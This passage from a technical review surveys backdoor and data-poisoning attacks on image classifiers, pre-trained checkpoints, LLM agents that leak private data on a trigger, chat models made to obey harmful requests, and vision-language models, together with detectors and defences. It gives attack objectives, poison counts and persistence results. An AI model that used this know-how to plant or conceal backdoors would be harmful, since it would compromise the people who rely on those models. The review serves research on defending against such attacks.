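*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* is more optimistic about fine-tuning. It argues that when a clean pre-trained transformer is fine-tuned on poisoned data, its ordinary knowledge and the backdoor are separate from the start. The paper's defence adds a small side network during training to absorb the backdoor, which reduced the attack's success rate to about 1% or less. The two findings can both be true, because poisoned images may be hard to tell apart by their features even though the backdoor's change to the network is easy to divert.

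### Newer detectors and newer networks

TaCT is still hard to detect, even with more recent detectors. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on ResNet-18 networks. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, TaCT | Signs, BadNets | Signs, TaCT |
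|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| IBD-PSC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| TED++ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

SCALE-UP brightens the image and IBD-PSC amplifies activations inside the network. Both then check whether the prediction stays the same, so, like STRIP, they depend on a trigger that dominates the prediction.

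TED and TED++ instead follow an image through the network's layers. At each layer, they rank a set of clean images by how close their features are to the new image's, and record the rank of the closest one from the predicted class. If a stop sign with the trigger is classified as a speed limit sign, its features may be closest to those of other stop signs in the early layers and to those of speed limit signs in later ones. Clean images rarely shift this way. TED++ also gives the worst possible rank to an image that is unusually far from every clean image of its predicted class. Neither method needs the trigger to work on other images, which probably explains why they work better against these backdoors.

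TED++ had only five clean images per class in these tests. It was weaker against a harder attack on Tiny-ImageNet, in which the trigger is source-specific and changes from image to image. It scored 0.79 there, compared with 0.34 for IBD-PSC.

Another approach is to search for triggers one source class at a time. Popovic and colleagues compared methods for detecting backdoors in finished models, allowing at most 5% false alarms. For patch triggers on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse found every many-to-one backdoor but only 21% of the one-to-one backdoors, and STRIP's detection rate fell from 97% to 10%. Their own method, which tests candidate triggers using only the model's outputs, found every backdoor of both kinds. But it found only about three-quarters of the one-to-one backdoors triggered by overlays and colour filters.

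Searching by source class takes longer because 43 classes make 1,806 possible pairs of source and target. For a patch on a vision transformer, the search took about a minute per target class. At that speed, searching every pair would take around 30 hours on one graphics processor. That is practical for a single important model, and the searches can run in parallel, but a thousand classes would mean almost a million pairs.

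Popovic and colleagues ran their one-to-one tests on convolutional networks, and there is little evidence on newer architectures. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers, even against ordinary many-to-one backdoors. *DetectViT* (2026), a detector made for transformers, compares the attention heads that combine information from different parts of an image. It was tested on four attacks, which did not include TaCT, and caught every triggered image from two of them.

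*BadPatches* is the closest match to the fine-tuning case. It fine-tuned three large pre-trained mixture-of-experts vision models on poisoned images. In these models, a router sends each small patch of an image to a few specialised sub-networks, and in two of the three it discards many patches. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, an ordinary square trigger worked on 1.6% of images in one of the models. Splitting the trigger into small pieces and placing them on the most prominent parts of the picture raised that to 84.5%. All the attacks were many-to-one. Cover images might be less reliable in such a model, because the router could discard the trigger and leave the network nothing to learn from them.

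## When the downloaded model already carries the backdoor

Most of the attacks described so far poison the victim's training data. An attacker can instead poison a pre-trained model that the victim downloads and fine-tunes on clean data. This makes a one-to-one backdoor much harder to plant, because the attacker finishes before the victim starts fine-tuning and never alters the victim's images.

A one-to-one backdoor needs a source class and a target class, but the victim may not have chosen their classes when the attacker publishes the model. For example, the publisher of a celebrity-recognition model cannot train it to label a triggered photograph as a particular company's employee, because the model has no output for that person. The victim also usually replaces the old head, which removes any weights there that made the backdoor selective. The attacker then controls only how the trigger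 changes the features. In the BadNets experiment with Swedish traffic signs, this was enough to cause errors but not to produce a particular wrong answer.

Later attacks made the model's answer to triggered inputs more predictable. Some tie the trigger to the features of a class the attacker expects the victim to add, while others tie it to a fixed feature vector that belongs to no class.

### Aiming at a class that does not exist yet

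Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called the first kind a latent backdoor. The attacker collects images of the future target class and computes φ, the typical features they produce at some layer K of the model. The attacker then continues training the model to minimise

ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · D(R_K(x′), φ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate. In the second term, R_K(x′) is the output of layer K for a triggered image x′, and D measures the distance between that output and φ. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

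When a victim adds the target class, freezes the layers up to K, and trains the remaining layers on clean photographs of that class, those layers learn to classify features near φ as the target class. Triggered images also produce features near φ, so the victim's clean training completes the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with 3 to 50 images of the target and then with only one.

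| Task | Success, several target images | Success, one target image | Clean accuracy, poisoned checkpoint | Clean accuracy, clean checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The accuracy columns are for the attack with several images. The accuracies are close except on faces, where the poisoned checkpoint lowered the victim's accuracy by 5.6 points. A victim would probably notice that drop only by fine-tuning a clean checkpoint as well.

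The attacker still has to guess the target. In one experiment, the attacker targeted several politicians at once, each with a separate trigger. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% for up to three politicians and fell to 60% for nine.

The attacker can't choose the source class. In the digit test, the victim's model recognised the digits 5 to 9, while the triggered images showed 0 to 4. A source class has to be one of the victim's own classes, so this test can't show whether the backdoor is limited to one source class. Yao and colleagues also report that triggered images from the victim's test data gave matching success rates, which suggests that the trigger worked on every class.

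### Aiming at a fixed vector

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, an attack that doesn't require guessing a class. It trains the model to output a fixed vector for any input with the trigger, while clean inputs keep their normal features. The attacker needs no images from the victim's task and doesn't need to know what the task is.

In exchange, the attacker gives up control of the target label. If the model turns a triggered input into the vector v, the victim's new head gives each class k the score w_k · v + b_k, where w_k and b_k are the head's weights and constant for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. The head starts from random weights, and clean training data rarely produces vectors near v, so the winning class depends partly on luck. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds,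 the same trigger led to different labels. They therefore planted six triggers with widely separated vectors, hoping that at least one would map to each label. An attacker would have to query the finished model to find out which trigger produces which label.

On three image tasks with only two classes each, NeuBA's best trigger for each class reached 100% attack success, both with VGGNet and with a vision transformer. When the VGGNet included batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, all six triggers led to the same class in two of the three tasks.

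More classes make the attack less reliable. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended NeuBA to six image datasets with between 10 and 257 classes and fine-tuned all the weights. The attack succeeded 56% to 82% of the time on a vision transformer, 49% to 64% on VGG-11 and 3% to 14% on ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation.

Their own attack, TransTroj, again targets a class the attacker chooses. The attacker downloads about ten pictures of the target from the web and averages their features. The trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image. The attacker first adjusts it so that the clean model's features for triggered images resemble the target's, then trains the model to strengthen the resemblance. After 20 epochs of full fine-tuning on clean data, the trigger worked on 91% to 100% of images across the same six datasets and three networks. One checkpoint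 aimed at "sunflower" succeeded at least 98% of the time on three datasets that contain sunflowers.

Some of that success may come from the trigger itself rather than the poisoned weights. A trigger fitted to a clean model is partly an adversarial example, so it could also fool a fine-tuned clean model to some extent. That would help explain why fine-tuning hardly weakens the trigger.

None of these three attacks is one-to-one, and making them so would be hard because each is designed to give every triggered image the same features. If the attack succeeds completely, the head receives identical input for a triggered stop sign and a triggered warning sign, so it must classify both the same way. The off-source rate then equals the attack success rate. An extractor could in principle respond to the trigger only on images of one kind, but its publisher would have to guess two of the victim's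 classes instead of one, and none of the three papers tests such an extractor.

### Why clean fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This makes clean retraining a possible way to remove a backdoor, but in the earlier results on poisoned flower photographs and on CIFAR-10, it sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes barely affected it.

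Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, apply the approximation behind gradient matching to forgetting. The backdoor loss is low when the trigger works. A clean training step weakens the backdoor if its gradient opposes the gradient of this loss, and strengthens it if the two gradients point in similar directions. In the toy model, clean images never activate the trigger feature, so the gradients are at right angles and, under this approximation, a clean step does neither.

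The approximation covers only one small step, so it doesn't settle what happens over a whole run. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared two triggers in a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. For a trigger made of rare words, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 70%. For a trigger chosen to align the gradients, the similarity was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100%. The more aligned trigger lasted better, as the approximation predicts, but a positive similarity should have protected both. The mismatch may be because the researchers measured gradients with respect to the model's last layer of features rather than its weights.

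The backdoor's success also depends on what the clean data contains. Zhang and colleagues found that NeuBA's triggers did much worse when they were words that already occurred in the victim's fine-tuning data, with average success below 20% on a spam-detection task. Clean examples that contain the trigger work like cover images, since they show the trigger with a correct label. An attacker can avoid such examples by picking a rare trigger.

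Which layers the victim trains matters at least as much. Yao and colleagues planted a latent backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers in the face model. Its success rate dropped to 0% once the victim also trained any earlier layer. However, training more layers on the same small dataset lowered clean accuracy, and people usually download a model because their own dataset is small.

Preventing a model from forgetting its original task can also preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues took a model that already carried their persistent trigger and fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. Its accuracy on the original review task fell to 81%, and the trigger's success rate fell to 67%. When they mixed clean review examples into the training, accuracy recovered to 88% and the trigger's success rate to 100%.

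Stronger cleaning methods can reduce accuracy on clean inputs or fail to remove the backdoor. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage. This cut NeuBA's success rate on the spam task from over 92% to about 2% on BERT, a language model, but on VGGNet it left one of the two waste-sorting triggers working 82% of the time. When Wang and colleagues pruned half the channels of a ResNet-18 backdoored with TransTroj, the trigger still worked on 90% of images, while clean accuracy fell from 88% to 77%.

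Cleaning can also damage abilities that the victim wasn't testing. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports this for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Three clean-data methods lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a CLIP model with a patch backdoor from 64% to between 41% and 52%.

Another option is distillation, in which the victim trains a new network to imitate the downloaded one on clean inputs. An artificial trigger doesn't appear in those inputs, so the new network has little chance to learn its effect. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the original network and almost never in the new one. But a backdoor that responded to a pattern found in clean images did carry over.

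### Measurements on agents and robots

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied language models that act as agents, using tools or websites to carry out tasks. They planted backdoors that made an agent send private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data and measured how often the attack still worked.

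For customer-service agents, the clean set had 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples. Only 70 came from the airline tasks used for testing, and the rest were general tool-use examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For web-browsing agents, the clean data was the original training set without the poisoned examples, and the rate stayed at 100%.

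These backdoors started out very strong. Half of the data used to plant the customer-service backdoor was poisoned, as was a quarter of the data for the web backdoor. But a separate test started from a model trained on data that was only 5% poisoned, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, the agent's success rate at its proper work rose from 35% to 45%, and the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the backdoor behaviour was never penalised.

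A year later, Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with agents that fix software. Their backdoor worked on every triggered test before clean fine-tuning. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of them in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion one and 7% in a 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning then left those rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

The share of poisoned data can't explain the gap, since about half of the data they used to plant the backdoor also contained the trigger. Part of the gap may come from how the papers score attacks. Boisvert and colleagues count a task as a successful attack if the agent leaks data at any point, whereas Zhan and colleagues generate a single continuation for each test. If an agent met the trigger at ten separate steps and leaked data 20% of the time at each, it would leak data in 89% of tasks. The training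 data and settings also differed, so the two papers do not establish how persistent an ordinary backdoor is.

A backdoor's initial strength seems to affect how well it survives clean fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues varied it in the 7-billion-parameter model while holding the agreement between gradients roughly constant, the weakest versions had a success rate of 23% afterward and the strongest up to 95%. Two backdoors that both score 100% at release can therefore have very different success rates after fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an intermediate result, a language-model backdoor that still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

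Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They planted a backdoor triggered by an everyday object, such as a blue mug, then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations of other tasks. Afterward, the attack success rate averaged 95.3% over four sets of tasks in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, compared with averages of 7.8% to 31.7% for three earlier attacks. The rate was 91.7% for a different model in a second simulator and 79.8% on a real robot arm.

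They attribute the difference to the backdoor's location in the model. Clean fine-tuning changed some parts of the model far more than others, and a backdoor planted only in the parts that changed most averaged 10.8%. This agrees with the result on latent backdoors, which survived only in layers the victim left unchanged.

"Attack success" here measures how far the trigger lowers the robot's success at its task, with a deduction if the robot also does worse without the trigger. The robot doesn't have to do any particular wrong thing, so there is no equivalent of a classifier's target class. The real-robot figure is also measured against a low baseline, since a clean model completed only 29% of the real tasks. In the hardest task, the mug cut the poisoned model's success from 18% to 2%.

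### Poisoned data and poisoned weights compared

| | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Weights aimed at an expected class | Weights tied to a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The victim's classes; for some clean-label poisons, the extractor | A class the victim will include and what it looks like; for latent backdoors, also which layers the victim will freeze | Nothing about the task |
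| What the victim can check | Every training image, the downloaded model and the finished model | The downloaded weights and the finished model | The same |
| Choice of target class | Any class | Any class the attacker guessed in advance | Left largely to chance |
| Choice of source class | Any class, though the trigger may leak | None in the published tests | None in the published tests |

Poisoned weights suit an attacker who wants to reach many victims and doesn't much mind which errors the model makes. One checkpoint can affect everyone who downloads it, including people whose data the attacker could not have reached. Poisoned data affects only those who train on it, but it lets the attacker design the backdoor around the victim's actual classes.

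Defences such as spectral signatures and activation clustering look for odd examples in the training data, so they don't help a victim who fine-tunes poisoned weights on clean data. The victim can still test the model itself, but such tests have a mixed record. Yao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a model with a latent backdoor, and the pattern it recovered looked very different from the real trigger. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. Unlike a victim of poisoned data, this victim can fix the problem by fine-tuning a different checkpoint from a trusted source on the same data.

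Poisoned data can target a chosen pair of classes much more precisely than a backdoored checkpoint can. The attacker can take images from one source class, poison them, label them as the target class and add cover images from other classes, as Tang and colleagues did with traffic signs. The publisher of a checkpoint could be as precise only if they knew the victim's classes beforehand, for instance when the victim uses a traffic-sign model without changing its classes.

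## Poisoned fine-tuning of language and vision-language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so it has no source or target class in the strict sense. The closest equivalents are a kind of request and a kind of response. For example, if a trigger phrase makes a chat model obey harmful requests, which it normally refuses, then harmful requests are the source and obeying is the target. A one-to-one backdoor would change the response to only one kind of request, and its off-source rate would be the share of triggered requests of other kinds that also got the target response.

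### Text classifiers with a named source and target

Text classifiers predict labels, as image classifiers do, so the image attacks apply to them almost unchanged. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), the attacker inserts a fixed sentence at a random place in some negative reviews and relabels them as positive. The only labels are positive and negative, so the trigger cannot cause misclassification into a third class.

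*T-Miner* (2021), a detector for backdoored text classifiers, includes a test on classifiers that label restaurant reviews as negative (one star), neutral (three stars) or positive (five stars). The trigger phrase changes the label of negative reviews to positive, but neutral reviews that contain it keep their correct label, like the cover images of Tang and colleagues. The detector flagged all 40 classifiers with this kind of backdoor, and 39 of them with a simpler search. These results are counts of models, not reviews, so they don't give an off-source rate.

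That is a much better result than Neural Cleanse achieved on traffic signs with cover images, probably because *T-Miner* starts from artificial texts of the source class and looks for added words that flip at least 60% of them. A trigger that works only on negative reviews passes that test easily. Popovic and colleagues' search by source class has the same advantage on images, and three classes make only six pairs to search.

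### Poison counts in fine-tuned chat models

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Most examples were ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The rest were harmful requests. Half of these were followed by a refusal, and the other half contained a trigger phrase and were followed by a harmful answer.

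The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only about three more examples, even though the poisoned share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. The formula is only a convenient summary that a computer search picked from many possible equations. Its predicted success rate can never exceed 86%, although one of the fine-tuned models obeyed 96% of triggered harmful requests.

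That model had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It still refused every harmful request without the trigger, and it refused 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but a model that had trained on 1,000 unpoisoned examples scored only 50%. The victim therefore could not infer from such a drop that the data contained poison.

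The experiment with harmful requests provides limited evidence because Souly and colleagues added a harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned example, so exactly half of the harmful requests were always poisoned. Only the number of ordinary, unrelated instructions grew independently. Adding them is like adding unrelated classes to an image dataset, which lowers the percentage of poisoned data but changes little that matters to the backdoor.

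In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. The clean examples were questions of the same kind with English answers, so adding more of them did change the proportion of poisoned examples within the source. The attack still needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

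The way the victim trains had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was 16 times lower. Poisoned examples were most effective when spread evenly through the dataset. If they all came at the start, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor. If they all came at the end, 100 or more could still plant it, unless the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, as it does in many real training runs.

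The training procedure suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. The Llama models passed through each dataset once, in batches of 32. Each poisoned example is therefore used in one training step and makes up 1/32 of that batch, however large the dataset is. More clean data adds steps without diluting the poisoned ones, and in the earlier toy model those extra steps would not change the trigger weights. If a victim trained for a fixed number of steps instead, they would train on fewer of the poisoned examples in a larger dataset, so the share would matter again.

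Neither experiment measures an off-source rate. In the first, harmless requests with the trigger would get a helpful answer anyway, so the backdoor has nothing to change. In the second, the trigger is meant to work on every question, which makes the backdoor many-to-one. The tests with a similar phrase measure how exactly the trigger has to match. An attacker might want a phrase that unlocks requests about one subject but not others, which would be closer to a one-to-one backdoor.

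### What the pre-training experiments add

Souly and colleagues also trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from random weights. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

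These results extend the finding that the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples to training from scratch and to models of different sizes, whereas the fine-tuning experiments varied only the amount of data. They also suggest that the attack's success depends partly on how many training steps include poison. When the researchers continued training a partly trained model and put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

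In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It adds that getting any chosen text into the training data is usually harder for an attacker than supplying a particular number of documents. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical this would be.

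### Shadowcast: a source and a target without a trigger

Vision-language models take an image and a question as input and produce a text answer. Many join a pre-trained image encoder to a language model, and developers commonly freeze the encoder during fine-tuning. An attacker who knows the encoder is then in the same position as one who poisons a frozen image classifier.

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model mistake one concept for another. They call the source class the "original concept" and the target class the "destination concept". They tried to make the model identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden in one test, and read a car's "check engine" light as a low-fuel warning in another.

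The attacker makes a poisoned example from a photograph of the target, such as Biden. Using feature collision, the attacker changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 to bring the photograph's features close to those of a photograph of Trump. The attacker then has one model describe the original photograph of Biden and another rewrite the description so that it clearly names him. The caption looks correct to a person, but the language model receives it with features typical of Trump.

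Xu and colleagues added such examples to 3,500 clean image descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the combined data with its encoder frozen. With 30 poisoned examples, more than 60% of answers about new source images named the target and not the source. With 50, the rate was over 95% for the politicians and over 80% for the warning lights. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

This attack has no trigger, so it is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, but it targets a whole concept rather than a single test image. Because the model misreads ordinary photographs of Trump, the attacker doesn't need access to the test image, but anyone who tries such a photograph can discover the error.

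The attack probably works without a trigger because the fine-tuning data contained few, if any, correctly captioned pictures of the source. If clean source images have the same effect here as in Clarke and colleagues' digit experiment, adding correctly captioned photographs of Trump should weaken Shadowcast, though it might take many of them.

The two general benchmarks would reveal little about whether the model also mistook other politicians for Biden, which would be the equivalent of leakage here. Testing the model on photographs of a few dozen other public figures would be enough to measure this.

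Two further tests replaced the target label with a misleading description, so that the model would describe junk food as nutritious in one and video games as good for physical health in the other. The video game test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained only on clean data already described gaming as healthy for about half of the test images.

As with image classifiers, the attack works best when the attacker has the same encoder as the target model. Xu and colleagues also made poisons with two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them against LLaVA-1.5. Success rates were lower but still generally rose with the number of poisons. Randomly resizing and cropping the training images didn't stop the attack, and JPEG compression stopped it in only one of the four tests.

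### A trigger tied to one word in CLIP

CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, has one encoder for images and one for text, and it matches a picture to a phrase by comparing their feature vectors. In a more recent experiment, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026, *Beyond Native Success*) trained the text encoder so that the source "automobile", together with a trigger, acts like the target "airplane". The altered model matched 99.1% of airplane pictures to the triggered automobile text, and its clean accuracy was 98%. Using "bird" or "cat" as the source worked equally well.

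This attacker publishes poisoned weights and does not touch the victim's data. Unlike the models in the earlier attacks on published weights, CLIP needs no new head when users describe the classes in words, so the attacker can tie the trigger to a particular source word in advance. If the victim instead trains a classifier on the image encoder's features, the backdoor succeeds only 0.2% of the time.

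The training objective includes a term that keeps the trigger from changing the vectors of other class names, which serves much the same purpose as cover images. Xiang and colleagues report a leakage of 0.24%, which measures how strongly pictures of other classes are drawn to the triggered automobile text. This low figure shows that the triggered text doesn't simply attract every picture, but it isn't an off-source rate, which would measure how often "truck" or "ship" with the trigger also acted like "airplane".

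### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

Souly and colleagues weakened their German-language backdoor with a method that doesn't require knowing its trigger. They fine-tuned two poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, and about 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. However, a defender has to know that the backdoor makes the model write German in order to choose those examples.

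Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, make a similar assumption and get a stronger effect. The defender knows what the backdoor does, such as making the model obey harmful requests, but not what triggers it. The method has two steps:

1. Plant a second backdoor with the same effect and a trigger the defender has chosen. For harmful requests, this means training on requests that contain the chosen trigger and are followed by harmful answers, along with untriggered requests followed by refusals.
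2. Remove the second backdoor by training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the chosen trigger.

The second step should also weaken the unknown backdoor if both backdoors work through the same changes inside the model. To check whether they do, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal activations on average. In the middle and later layers, the shifts caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was often between 0.6 and 0.8.

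Fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones planted the unknown backdoors. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then obeyed harmful requests that contained a trigger, with and without a defence. BEEAR, an earlier method, looks for a change to the model's activations that produces harmful answers, and trains the model to resist it.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
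|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

Each rate comes from a single training run and 99 test requests, so one request changes it by about a percentage point. The method gave similar results on Mistral and on Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models usually remained about as helpful as before, except that Mistral's helpfulness score fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale when the defender cleaned an already poisoned model.

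The dummy backdoor may not be the only reason the defence works. Before the defender planted anything, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor obeyed 33% of harmful requests containing the defender's trigger word, compared with 5% of those without any trigger. Its backdoor evidently responded to other odd words too, so training the model to refuse requests with an odd word might have weakened that backdoor even if the defender hadn't planted a dummy one first. None of the five defences used for comparison tests this. The explanation is less convincing for the model with the Shakespearean trigger, which obeyed only 9% of harmful requests containing the same word.

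The defender needs to know the backdoor's effect. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it obey harmful requests, removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but did not lower it on Mistral. A defender could plant several dummy backdoors, but could not cover every possible effect on a model that writes free text. The possible effects on an image classifier can be listed, because every backdoor must make it output one of its classes. A version of this defence for classifiers might need one dummy for each target class, or one for each pair of classes if the backdoor is one-to-one.

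Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal shifts differ from those of any likely dummy.

### Which image results have a counterpart in newer models

The best-supported finding is that the basic attack, a visible trigger paired with a false label or answer, works in fine-tuned chat models and in the vision-language models that Yang and colleagues poisoned, including Qwen3-VL. The number of poisoned examples matters in language models, as it does in image classifiers, and the language experiments tested this over a much wider range of dataset sizes than the image experiments did. In both kinds of model, fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors but not others.

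Shadowcast uses a method similar to feature collision, but without a trigger and only on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. None of these experiments uses feature collision to make correctly captioned images that plant a hidden patch trigger in a vision-language model.

The evidence is weakest for selectivity. The CLIP backdoor comes closest to a one-to-one backdoor, but its attacker controlled the weights. For a chat or vision-language model fine-tuned on poisoned data, these experiments don't show how far a trigger meant for one kind of input spreads to others, whether clean examples of the source make it spread further, or how many correctly answered triggered examples would be needed to limit the spread. The last two effects are large in small image networks, and measuring them on an open model with 8 billion parameters would take fairly little compute.

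Results from image models or older language models may not hold for newer language models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, re-tested several published attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. Attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. Earlier work had found that backdoors planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to other languages in larger models, but in the re-tests they did not carry over at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
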